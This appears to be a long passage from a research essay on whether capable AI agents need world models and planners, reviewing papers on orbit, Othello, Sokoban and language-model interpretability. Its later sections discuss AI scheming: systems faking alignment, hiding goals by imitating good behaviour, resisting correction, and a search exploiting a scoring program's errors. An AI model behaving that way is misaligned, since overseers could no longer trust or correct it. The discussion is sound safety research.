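These theorems belong to a tradition that began with the good regulator theorem. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) claims that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic to (have the same form as) the system it regulates. The paper concludes that making a model is necessary.

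Conant and Ashby's proof shows much less. According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem establishes, under strong assumptions, that a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, which Conant and Ashby then interpret as a model. But that policy could be to take the same action in every state. If an open valve keeps a tank at the right level whatever flows in, the best and simplest regulator leaves it open, and by this standard that regulator is a model of the tank.

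Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that the definition of an internal model is so broad that it includes systems that don't use one. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, prove a different version of the theorem, in which an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having a model. That model is part of the observer's description, so the theorem can't establish what is inside the regulator.

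Wentworth gives the good regulator theorem no credit because, like coherence theorems, it describes only behavior. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), he says the original paper's title and summary may be the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper, since people normally take "making a model" to mean reconstructing the system's variables internally. He also offers a modified theorem in which an optimal regulator of minimal size does have to construct a model, provided there is an information bottleneck, a point inside the system through which only limited information can pass. Conditions like this might make it possible to infer how a system is organized from what it knows.

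The theorem of Richens and colleagues is much stronger than the good regulator theorem, because it recovers the actual probabilities of the environment, which a regulator with one fixed response could not supply. But the extraction procedure uses only the policy, so two systems that make the same choices yield the same world model, however they work inside. This result therefore also fails Wentworth's standard.

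An examiner could recover an accurate world model from a lookup table small enough to fit on a phone, even though the agent using it would only look up answers. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. With 500 trials, each combination has about 500 useful values of k, so storing the right opening choices would take about a million rows. Another 2,000 rows would be enough to record how to get back to each state and which action to repeat there.

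(A table that handled every possible goal would be far larger, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, by Cifuentes's count. The proofs need only a small subset of them.)

An engineer could also shorten the table. For each combination, the rows give one answer up to some value of k and the other from there on, so the switching point could replace all 500 rows. That point is the estimated probability multiplied by 500. A cap on program length, like the one in Altair's filter, would therefore favor something that looks more like a world model. The shortened program would still contain no search, since it would answer each question by comparing two numbers.

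### What a refutation could still show

Even if the conjecture were refuted, these theorems would still show that, under their assumptions, the policy of a sufficiently general agent with long goals must contain accurate information about the environment transitions its goals depend on. This is the informational presence of a world model. A world model would be structurally present if an identifiable part of the system held this information and other parts could query it.

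A refutation could still show that the information is scattered, as in Flint's tangled agent, which never stores an overall picture of the world. If that agent chose as well as an agent with separate parts, an examiner could extract the same probabilities from both. Richens and colleagues point out that a neural network's policy is a function of its activations, so the activations must contain the information too. But the information need not be in one place or in a form that an auditor could easily read.

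The agent may also not use this information to plan. Richens and colleagues state that they prove a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. They recover the environment's real dynamics, which may differ from any model the agent itself uses. Their theorem can also underestimate what an agent knows, since a system with an excellent model and a poor planner might fail too many goals for the theorem to apply.

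Finally, the system could have the information without doing any search itself, as the lookup table does. If a planner filled in the table, this would be a case of displacement.

The theorems are also compatible with Brooks's idea. They require an agent to commit itself before it can observe the results, whereas many real tasks allow a system to act, see what happens and correct its mistakes. A system that could perform well only by correcting its mistakes would not meet the theorems' premise, and a refutation based on such systems might show that they start with very little knowledge. These systems would be at a disadvantage wherever the first mistake had serious consequences.

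For agents that do meet the premise, the information is useful beyond the tasks that produced it. Richens and colleagues note that an accurate world model is enough, in principle, to find a good policy for any well-defined objective in the same environment. The experiments with the simulated arm are a small example. A competent system with no planner could therefore contain much of the knowledge a planner would need, and someone could extract it and add the planner later.

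## Whether today's AI systems are counterexamples

Most of the trained networks in which researchers have found little structure are not counterexamples to the conjecture, because they don't steer anything. They predict the next position of a planet or the next move in a board game. Studies of them still show what training produces when a system can score well without learning the rules of its domain.

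### Accurate orbits without the law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the law behind them. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets going around a sun and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, to predict each next position. Its predictions for solar systems it had never seen were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how well predictions fit the data, and 1 is a perfect fit.)

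Kepler could also predict orbits, from the rule that they are ellipses, decades before Newton explained them with a law of force. To test whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further to predict gravitational force, giving it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system. A network that already organized its knowledge around masses, distances and velocities should need only a few such examples to work out the rest, but this network's predictions for the other points were poor.

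They then repeated the exercise with 10,000 simulated solar systems and used symbolic regression to find the law implied by the network's predictions. Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The method returned a different formula for each of five samples, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not include distance. When a simple predictor had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, the same method recovered Newton's law all five times.

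Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model the orbits of five planets with ten force values per orbit, and asked it to fill in the remaining values without telling it that they were forces. Most of the results were poor, but the trial was small and newer models have since replaced all three.

The orbit network's failure depends heavily on how Vafa and colleagues set up the training. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) points out that the original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and initially gave every bin an unrelated random code, so the network had to learn that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Even after training, a linear formula could recover the true coordinates from the codes with an R² of only about 0.86. A network that represents positions this inaccurately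 can't calculate distances well, let alone forces.

Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers on plain coordinates, and added noise to the past positions so that the network would learn to tolerate its own errors. What the network learned depended on how many past positions it was given. They measured this with linear probes, which are simple formulas used to predict a quantity from a network's activations. With 100 past positions, the probes predicted the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less precisely (about 0.9). With only two past positions, they predicted the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9.

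The network with the longer memory also made better predictions. Selecting for accuracy alone would therefore have favored Kepler's approach over Newton's, even though the same type of network could learn either.

For the conjecture, the difference matters most when something interferes with the planet. Suppose a rocket engine changes the planet's speed. A network that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions will for a while be fitting one curve to parts of two orbits. A network that calculates the force from the last two positions recovers much sooner. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the second type of model would generalize to situations far from its training, but they didn't test this. An agent interferes with its environment whenever it acts, so unlike a passive predictor, it has a reason to learn the consequences of interference. The theorem of Richens and colleagues concerns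 agents with goals that take many steps, so it doesn't apply to the orbit network.

These experiments show that excellent performance on one task is weak evidence for a unified world model, one that serves many tasks, but they aren't evidence that a system could steer the world without such a model.

### Heuristics and fractured representations

Othello is a cleaner test because the state of the world is just the arrangement of tiles on a board. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 20 million games, recorded as lists of moves. Its top prediction for the next move was legal 99.9% of the time, which suggests the model keeps track of the board.

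To check, they gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network further on 100 labeled games, and repeated this with 100 different sets of labels. If the network generalized by board, it would give the same label to two games that reached the same board by different routes, and often different labels to games that reached different boards. It scored 0.70 for treating the same boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, on scales where 0 is no better than an uninformative model and 1 is perfect. A transformer that had never seen Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, learning to play legal moves had not made the network more likely to generalize by board.

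Vafa and colleagues suggest that a network trained to predict Othello moves tends to group boards by which moves are legal next. When they trained it further to reconstruct the board, it often put tiles in the wrong places but still got the set of legal moves right, which is all its original training required.

Another result in the same paper is strong evidence that the network has learned a good deal about the board. On the task of deciding which player had more tiles, prior training on Othello raised the transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96%. The network seems able to use information about the board when a task requires it, but not to generalize from that information by default.

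Earlier research on arithmetic had suggested something similar. In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues reported that language models do sums with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of narrow rules that together give the right answer, rather than one general algorithm. Each rule covers many inputs and can apply to new ones, so the collection isn't a lookup table. But someone looking for a single part of the network that does addition might not find one.

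*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) hypothesizes that when conventional training optimizes a network for a fixed objective, the network's information about one concept tends to be split into several disconnected pieces, and pieces that should be independent tend to interfere with one another. The paper compares the result to badly written software, with the same logic copied into many files.

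Their evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Such a network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its color, so running it on every pixel produces the whole image. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, an experiment in open-ended evolution where later networks build on the patterns of earlier ones. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train a second network to draw the same skull. Because every neuron's output can be displayed as an image, they could compare how the two networks build the picture. The evolved network had a fairly orderly internal structure, while the trained one was fractured, and changing its connections was far less likely to vary the picture in a meaningful way than changing the evolved network's.

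This is a good modern version of the bubblesort and quicksort example, in which very different mechanisms produce identical behavior. It also makes entanglement between modeling and planning more plausible, although Kumar and colleagues use "entangled" more broadly, for interference between any functions that should be independent. A network with a thoroughly fractured representation would probably be entangled in both senses.

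But drawing a skull involves no planning, and the picture is a very small environment. Kumar and colleagues call it a toy domain and offer the comparison with language models as an analogy. They also say that some form of gradient descent might produce much tidier networks.

### A planner that nobody built

Chess seems a better candidate for a counterexample, since a strong player has to handle an enormous variety of positions and an opponent who interferes. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a transformer that plays strong chess with no explicit search. But they trained it to reproduce the evaluations of Stockfish, a conventional chess program that does search. This is at least a case of displacement, like the chip that stores a planner's moves.

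Even without an explicit search, the network may still be searching internally. In the same year, Jenner and colleagues found evidence of look-ahead inside another chess-playing network. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) points out that they did not investigate whether that network could plan more generally.

Bush and colleagues looked for that capacity in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. A careless push can make a level impossible to finish. The agent had learned by trial and reward over 250 million moves, and it was "model-free", meaning its designers hadn't given it a world model. Bush and colleagues say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

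For each square of the grid, a linear probe used the agent's activations to predict in which direction, if any, the agent would next push a box off that square. Another probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Both did far better than probes given only the board. Drawn as arrows on the grid, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

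Bush and colleagues then watched the arrows change as the agent computed. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, the agent began with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When they made the agent wait five steps before moving, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the arrows matched its later actions more closely.

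The arrows matter mainly if they affect the agent's behavior, so Bush and colleagues tested whether they do. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the agent's activations to remove the short route from its plan and insert the beginning of the long one. Depending on which layer of the network they altered, the agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of trials, compared with 28% to 34% when they inserted random patterns. A similar change to the route of a box worked in 56% to 81% of trials, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns.

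This is strong evidence that training for competence can produce a search process that nobody designed. It counts only modestly against a general refutation, because it comes from a few agents in simple games. Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

The Sokoban agent also doesn't clearly have the structure that Wentworth asked for. The plan is readable in all three layers, but the study didn't isolate a separate world model that the planning part uses. The interventions changed the agent's route but not its goal, and nobody showed that the same search would work with a different goal, such as moving every box into a corner. The agent could plan and still be partly entangled, as in Flint's construction.

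### Unspoken steps in language models

Language models are harder to study than a Sokoban agent because there is no grid on which to draw their plans. Researchers can instead look for words that a model is disposed to produce but hasn't yet produced. A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, making one pass through its layers for each. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) calculated, for every token in a model's vocabulary, the activation pattern that makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. They could then read off the words that were active at any point in a pass, or swap one for another and see what changed.

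Anthropic reported in 2025 that a language model can choose a rhyme before it writes the line that ends with it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by giving a model a first line that ended in "night". At the start of the second line, the pattern for "fight" was active, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When they replaced that pattern with the one for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The model chose "morning" to suit the ending it was going to write. This is a simple kind of planning, although it covers only a few words and the test doesn't show that the model compared several endings.

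Other tests used factual prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", where a model has to identify the spider without naming it. Swapping the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, swaps like this produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. When a model had to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in a single pass, the patterns for 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in that order in successive layers.

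A list of separate responses would not behave like this. Gurnee and colleagues also made the same swap, from France to China, in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed to match. This suggests that one representation of the country serves several tasks, as it would in a unified world model. But swaps of this kind worked in only 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, or 101 at double strength, and they were least reliable for numbers.

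Much of what the models do bypasses these patterns. After reading a passage in Spanish, a model could name a famous author in that language, and swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed its answer from García Márquez to Hugo. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model kept writing fluent Spanish despite the same swap. With the strongest patterns suppressed, models could still write and understand text but had trouble with more complex reasoning.

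A single pass through the model contains both routines that run without a shared representation and short chains of reasoning that depend on one. Gurnee and colleagues warn that their method is approximate and mainly finds concepts that a single token can express. They also don't claim to have found separate modules. Their results are evidence against the idea that language models are nothing but stored responses. But the number of layers limits how many reasoning steps could fit into one pass, and the paper doesn't show a general search process within a pass.

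### Whether training favors search

The studies so far cover particular networks, whereas a general refutation would be a claim about what selection usually produces. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) argues that selection favors search, because training tends toward simple solutions and a short program that searches for good actions can replace a long list of what to do in each situation.

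Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, objects that this argument wrongly measures simplicity by program length, which ignores how long a program takes to run. Human programmers often write short programs that search, because their own time costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent instead adjusts the numbers inside a computation of fixed size to find the settings that perform best within that budget. The budget might be 50 steps in sequence, with 100 million multiplications and additions per step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results.

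When a network has a fixed amount of computation, whatever it uses for search is unavailable for anything else. Suppose it takes ten sequential steps to predict the result of one move. A network with 50 steps can look five moves ahead, but then has no steps left to judge the position it reaches. If it compares 100 moves in parallel, each gets a hundredth of the arithmetic. The network might play better if it used the same computation to recognize good moves directly. Vendrov therefore expects something more like "a diffuse bundle of heuristics", though he says we don't really know what gradient descent selects for in realistic environments.

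If he is right, this is also a problem for Altair's filter, which limits a program's length but not how much it computes within a step. Ordinary training does nearly the opposite, so a theorem about the filter could be true without describing trained networks.

Vendrov states several limits to his argument. It concerns only search, so training might still produce systems that represent a desired outcome and act to reduce their distance from it, as a thermostat does. Training might also favor search in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes, because there would be no shortcut. And some selection processes do reward short descriptions. Evolution has to fit everything into a genome of limited size, and future training methods could have a similar constraint.

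Part of the disagreement that followed was about what "search" means. Vendrov uses the word for a process that evaluates candidates and returns the best one, and he considers a process more search-like if it evaluates more candidates. Wentworth replied that this describes an inefficient kind of search, and that good search processes spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies. Vendrov answered that, by his definition, a person who solves a problem by considering a few dozen possibilities is not doing much search.

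The conjecture uses Wentworth's broader sense, so Vendrov's argument would not refute it even if it were entirely correct. A network could have a general method for turning goals into plans without listing candidates. The argument does, however, give a reason to doubt that simplicity alone will produce such a method.

Another commenter defended the link between training and simplicity on different grounds, arguing that more of a network's parameter settings produce simple behaviors than complicated ones, so training from a random starting point is more likely to end at a simple behavior. Vendrov replied that this needs extra assumptions, because if a model is just a square table of numbers that transforms its input, its behavior in general has no description shorter than the table itself. Neither settled how strong the preference for short descriptions is in real networks.

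The Sokoban result fits both Vendrov's view and Wentworth's, because Sokoban levels resemble the irregular mazes where Vendrov expected search to appear. A test could distinguish the two views by using a domain full of exploitable regularities, where Vendrov would expect mostly heuristics and Wentworth would still expect a general search process.

### Search spread over many passes

Vendrov's budget applies to a single pass, but a language model that writes out its reasoning gets another pass for every token, so it can do things that would not fit into one. For example, a model planning a delivery route might write down one order of stops, calculate that it totals 14 kilometers, try another order that totals 11, discard the first and look for further improvements. The text records the candidates and the best one so far, so no single pass has to generate and compare all the routes. The whole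 process still takes in a problem and returns a plan.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen this habit. Bush and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained mainly by that method, which learned to notice and correct mistakes in its written reasoning. Ordinary software around the model can also supply the search, for example by asking the model for 20 versions of a piece of code, running tests on each and keeping one that passes.

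Suppose each pass through the model is little more than a table of shallow circuits, as one 2026 post proposes. The process that produces a plan would still include search, and whether this counts against the conjecture depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. If the system is a single pass, the search happens outside it, which is displacement. If the system is the model together with everything it writes, the search happens inside it, so there is no counterexample.

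The wider boundary is the natural one for an AI that carries out long tasks, because it takes the whole process to produce the competence that makes the AI a candidate for the conjecture. The route planner above might not find a good route if it had to answer in one token. Evidence that single passes don't search would therefore tell us little about agents that work for hours.

When a transformer processes a new token, it can use activations from earlier positions as well as the text. Part of a search could therefore be in the text and part in the activations, with no clean boundary between them. Such a system would be displaced if we consider a single pass, but entangled if we consider the whole system.

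### The lookup-table theory and how to test it

A different challenge to structure is based on language models' errors. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (Cunningham, 2026), an unfinished draft, proposes that a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. Language models are trained on more data than any person has seen but generalize less well, so they should be unusually bad at rare tasks.

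Researchers could test this theory. Tasks vary in difficulty and in rarity, meaning how seldom people face them. The theory predicts that rarity, relative to difficulty, should be a better predictor of success for language models than for people. Cunningham compares chess with "chmess", a version of chess with slightly different rules. Suppose that people solve 60% of a set of chess puzzles and 50% of equally hard chmess puzzles, while a model solves 90% and 30%. That would support the theory. If the model instead solved 90% and 80%, the result would count against it.

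The test needs a measure of similarity that doesn't depend on the results. Otherwise, anyone could explain a success by saying that the training data must have contained something similar. Cunningham also allows that a model can perform a rare task by breaking it into common ones, such as multiplying two numbers and then naming the capital of Bolivia. But choosing a sequence of familiar steps that leads to an unfamiliar goal is most of what people mean by planning, so a system could fit the theory and still contain a planner.

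A poor score at chmess also wouldn't show that a model doesn't search. A player who looks several moves ahead still has to judge the positions at the end, and judgments learned from ordinary chess may be wrong under the new rules. The theory is mainly about where competence comes from and how far it extends. It would become evidence for a general refutation only if researchers could also show that models achieve unfamiliar goals without assembling any plan.

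### What the evidence supports

None of these studies provides a clear counterexample. The orbit, Othello and picture networks don't steer anything, and the chess transformer learned from a program that searches. Entanglement has more support, since planning and shared knowledge appear in networks where nobody has identified the separate modules that Wentworth describes. Displacement is common in language models that reason in text or work inside other programs. We lack evidence for a general refutation, and the Sokoban agent suggests that such a refutation would at least need exceptions.

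The available methods are also much better at detecting structure than at ruling it out. Bush and colleagues had to guess which concepts a Sokoban planner might use before they could probe for them. Vafa and colleagues had to specify the world model they were testing for, and Liu and colleagues note that their probes have the same limitation. A network that organized its knowledge in an unfamiliar way could fail all of these tests and still have a world model.

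To refute the conjecture convincingly in general, researchers would need agents that perform well across many different environments, including ones where the agents can't rely on a teacher that searches. They would have to test these agents for plans that improve with extra computing time and for plans that change behavior when altered, and find neither in most of them. They would also have to show that their methods reliably detect planning in comparable agents known to plan, since otherwise the methods might just have missed it.

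## The argument that a refutation would be good news

Dovetail expects a refutation to be good news because it thinks that competent systems without agent-like structure would be less dangerous. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The danger of advanced AI lies in agent-like structure.
2. Competence does not require that structure.
3. The systems we build will therefore mostly lack it.
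4. In a system that lacks it, bad tendencies stay local, and training can remove them.

If all four premises are true, developers can make most capable systems safe by fairly ordinary training. A refutation of the conjecture would establish the second, and a general refutation might establish the third. The first and fourth need separate support, because neither is about what competence requires.

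### Whether the danger lies in the structure

Dovetail writes in *Defining agents* that "agents are dangerous". Its reason is the one in *Behavior versus structure*, that agent-like structure makes behavior generalize.

If agents are dangerous because their behavior generalizes, a refutation would undercut the reason for thinking that systems without agent-like structure are safer. The conjecture is about systems that already steer the world reliably across many environments, so a counterexample would be a system whose behavior generalizes without agent-like structure, and it may be dangerous too. For example, a trading program that drives its rivals out of every market it enters does them the same harm even if its engineers look inside and find no planner.

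Dovetail could reply that agent-like structure makes behavior generalize further than anything else does. A lookup table, for example, fails on any history it doesn't list. This is a good reply for tables, but it makes a refutation less reassuring the more environments the counterexample can handle without a planner.

Dovetail also argues more broadly that a system's internal structure determines every way it could act, and therefore which inputs lead to dangerous behavior. This is a good reason to study how AI systems work inside. But because it is true of any structure, it gives us no reason to think that systems without planners are safe.

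Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, went further and denied that the worrying property is structural at all. He was trying to define goal-directedness, the property of following a goal. He argued that two systems that behave identically in every environment are equally goal-directed, even if one contains a huge lookup table and the other a little person. People want the concept to help them predict whether a system will be safe and competitive, which depends only on what the system does. Shimi accepted that engineers usually have to examine a system's internals to find out how it will behave, but he considered the internals evidence of goal-directedness rather than part of its definition.

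One commenter answered with an analogy to anger. Knowing whether people are angry helps us predict whether they are safe to be around, but two equally angry people may not be equally safe, since one of them might be tired and go to bed. A property can therefore help predict safety without being purely behavioral. Anger would also be very hard to define by behavior, because an angry person may only fantasize about hitting someone, and a calm person can pretend to be angry.

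Shimi replied that if someone always acted exactly as an angry person would, the difference between real and pretended anger wouldn't matter to anyone trying to avoid a punch. He conceded that nobody could know behavior that completely, and that his original argument probably failed.

The commenter's second example was AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. The full program searches through possible continuations of the game. Its value network judges positions without searching and still plays very well. The two would be difficult to tell apart from their moves, but knowing which one is playing helps a great deal in predicting what it will do in a new position.

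Another commenter objected more directly to the first premise, arguing that goal-directedness is sufficient but not necessary for a misaligned AI to be dangerous. A misaligned AI without it could still make large, irreversible changes too quickly for anyone to stop, as nuclear weapons can. This objection holds whether goal-directedness is a matter of behavior or of structure.

In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi no longer defined goal-directedness purely in terms of behavior. He said that people care about a range of possible behaviors, such as resisting correction, and that even a structural definition would have to pick out structures that lead to them. He also saw more and more value in considering what a system might believe, given its training. A commenter asked about deception, since a goal-directed system could temporarily imitate any behavior it was physically capable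 of. Shimi answered that the system must eventually act on its goal to achieve it, though he wasn't sure that anyone could detect the deception.

"Eventually" could be too late for a developer. Structure matters most here, because a planner can find harmful actions that nobody trained it to take and may have a reason to hide them. So a weaker version of the first premise still holds, namely that agent-like structure is one important source of danger. A system without that structure would lack this source of danger, though it may have others.

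### Goals as inner objects

The most worrying part of agent-like structure is the representation of what the system values. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue that this worry depends on a mistaken picture of goals. They are responding to the fear of scheming, where an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to pursue its own. Joe Carlsmith, whose report *Scheming AIs* is their main target, noted that some accounts of schemers assume a "goal slot", whose contents one could change without changing the machinery that achieves goals. Wentworth's search module, which accepts a range of goals, fits this description.

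Belrose and Pope use "goal realism" for the view that such inner goals explain behavior. They defend "goal reductionism", the view that a system learns many heuristics that become active in different contexts, and that talking about its goals is a way of summarizing what it does.

Belrose and Pope also argue that training will usually produce systems more specialized than one with a fully separate goal. They quote Beren Millidge, who points out that a system with a fully separate goal has to keep information that is useless for its current goal in case another goal needs it, and can't take shortcuts that only work for one task. A taxi that only ever drives to the airport, for example, doesn't need a map of the rest of the city. This is a reason to doubt Wentworth's version of the conjecture, but the result might just be entanglement, and an entangled system could still plan, as the airport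 taxi could if a road were closed.

Belrose and Pope's second argument is that an inner objective may have little to do with what the system ends up doing. They imagine a hospital that asks a language model for N possible plans for an operation, scores each plan by how likely it is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the one with the lowest score. This search becomes more powerful as N grows. Because the scoring program learned from past medical plans, they expect the search to find plans that exploit the program's errors, such as telling the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They don't expect it to find a plan to blackmail the hospital's administrators to prevent lawsuits.

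This example doesn't help the argument that a refutation would be good news, because the hospital system has a search process and an explicit objective. If Belrose and Pope are right that it still wouldn't scheme, then a planner with an objective is less dangerous than the first premise assumes, and it matters less whether the conjecture is true. Even if the system doesn't scheme, the patient still doesn't get the operation.

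The third argument starts from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's claim that natural selection can't settle whether a frog aims at flies or at little black dots, because in its usual surroundings either aim catches the same flies. Fodor took this to be a problem for the theory of natural selection, but Belrose and Pope think it is a problem for the idea of precise inner goals. They say evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to encounter, and that training has the same task, which is much easier than instilling a precise goal.

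The reassurance then depends on which situations are likely. In a room full of drifting black pellets, a frog that snaps at dots would fill up on pellets, whether or not it had a goal in Fodor's sense. A system made only of heuristics could fail in a similar way.

David Mathers objected that the fuzziness of a goal doesn't show that there is no inner goal. A particular pattern of firing neurons might be what makes the frog snap, even if nothing determines whether the pattern represents flies or dots. Carlsmith gave the example of buying a plane ticket to New York. He buys it because he wants to go there, and he represents both that goal and how the ticket helps him reach it. If AI systems reason about explicit goals as people do, then they have goals in a fairly strong sense.

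Matthew Barnett added that people will deliberately design AI systems with goals, and that some of those goals will turn out to be wrong. Belrose answered that she and Pope had not meant to deny that some AI systems will be well described as having goals.

Carlsmith also conceded that scheming becomes a much stranger hypothesis if AI systems are goal-directed only in a weak sense. This supports a modest version of the optimistic argument. A schemer has to have a goal beyond its training and plan how to achieve it. A general refutation would be evidence that most systems don't do this, and so would lower the probability of one of the most dangerous kinds of failure.

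### From one counterexample to most systems

An isolated counterexample would establish the second premise but not the third. Some people play excellent chess blindfolded, so good chess doesn't require seeing the board, but nearly every player looks at it.

AlphaGo's value network could already play Go very well without search, but the engineers still added search to the full program. If search makes a system stronger, developers have a reason to include it even when the system would be competent without it.

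A general refutation would come much closer to establishing the third premise, but it still wouldn't cover what developers add after training. "Mostly" is also a weak guarantee. If 99 of the 100 most widely used systems had no planner, the remaining one could still be the most capable.

In the comments on *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, one reader suggested why the conjecture might fail in general for networks trained by gradient descent. Evolution makes random changes and keeps the ones that help over a whole lifetime, so it favors a general ability to learn, which helps every time an animal uses it. Gradient descent changes each number in the network in whatever direction improves its results on particular examples, which favors narrow fixes. Another reader objected that evolution also mostly produces narrow intelligence, and that humans are an outlier. Nobody in the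 discussion offered a test, and the first reader called the idea unpolished.

One might try to reach the third premise more quickly by counting. Perhaps far more competent programs lack a planner than contain one, so training would probably produce one without a planner. Belrose and Pope's essay mainly attacks this form of reasoning, although it was responding to a pessimistic argument. According to that argument, many different goals would lead a system to scheme and still score well in training, while an honest system's goals have to be quite specific, so we should expect training to produce a schemer.

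They reply with a parody. Suppose someone trains a network to add four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers, from 0 to 19,998. In a real experiment that they cite, the network saw only 992 of the questions. The number of functions that get all 992 right is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

which is a number with more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions give nonsense for the questions the network hasn't seen. By the logic of the counting argument, the trained network should too, but it actually learns to add.

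Gradient descent does not select at random from the networks that fit the training data. Some of those networks fail on new examples, and they aren't hard to reach. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately rewarded networks for failing on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training examples but less than 53% accurate on the others, where guessing would give 50%. Their parameters were also close to those of an ordinarily trained network, which was 98.5% accurate on new examples.

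Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possible outcome when there is no reason to favor any. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the outcomes. A 2026 post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random within the circle.

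Evan Hubinger replied that the essay makes a subtle but basic mathematical mistake. According to the discussion on LessWrong, the parody counts functions, but training adjusts a network's settings, and more settings produce simple functions than complicated ones. A count of settings would therefore predict that networks generalize. Steven Byrnes similarly argued in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that a short specification leaves the rest of a program free to vary, so favoring simple programs means favoring those that come in many versions. He concluded that a correct count can predict good generalization and still favor schemers, because almost any goal gives a system that understands its situation a reason to answer correctly during training.

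Byrnes's argument explicitly assumes a system that can already plan and deceive, because he is asking about very powerful AI. A general refutation would challenge that assumption, since it would suggest that training usually reaches high competence without producing a planner. This would help the optimist by removing from the argument most of the systems whose goals Byrnes counts.

Carlsmith defended a looser use of counting. If all we know about Bob is that he ate out in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, we should give substantial probability to a Chinese restaurant. But if we learn that Bob loves Mexican food, the number of each kind matters much less. Carlsmith would rather see direct evidence about what training favors than a long dispute about the principle of indifference. Barnett agreed with Belrose and Pope that the counting argument is weak,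 but he thought it too early to accept their estimate that the probability of spontaneous scheming is "perhaps 0.1% or less", partly because training might mistakenly reward a system for scheming.

Optimists have to meet the same standard. In the comments on the 2026 post, its author gives a biological example. Of all the possible genomes that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, since most would produce blobs of brain. Yet evolution easily produces smart animals with legs, because legs are useful. Similarly, even if most competent programs lack a planner, training might still regularly produce planners where planning is useful. The Sokoban agent, for example, learned to plan although nobody designed it to. Support for the third premise therefore has to come from evidence about training and engineering, which is still limited.

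### Misbehavior in a network of shallow circuits

The fourth premise needs an explanation of what a capable system contains instead of a planner, and why its faults would be easy to fix. The most developed one is in *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, which a writer using the name niplav published in March 2026. Niplav writes that if someone had told him in 2019 how capable language models would be by 2026, he would have expected nearly uncontrollable optimizers that ruthlessly pursued their goals, but the models he was using didn't seem to be like that.

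His explanation begins with circuits, small parts of a network that each do one job. A network can hold more circuits than its size suggests, because several can use the same neurons as long as only a few are active at once. Researchers call this computation in superposition. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) proves that a network d neurons wide can imitate certain circuits about d^1.5 wide. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a network 10,000 neurons wide could imitate such a circuit roughly a million wide.

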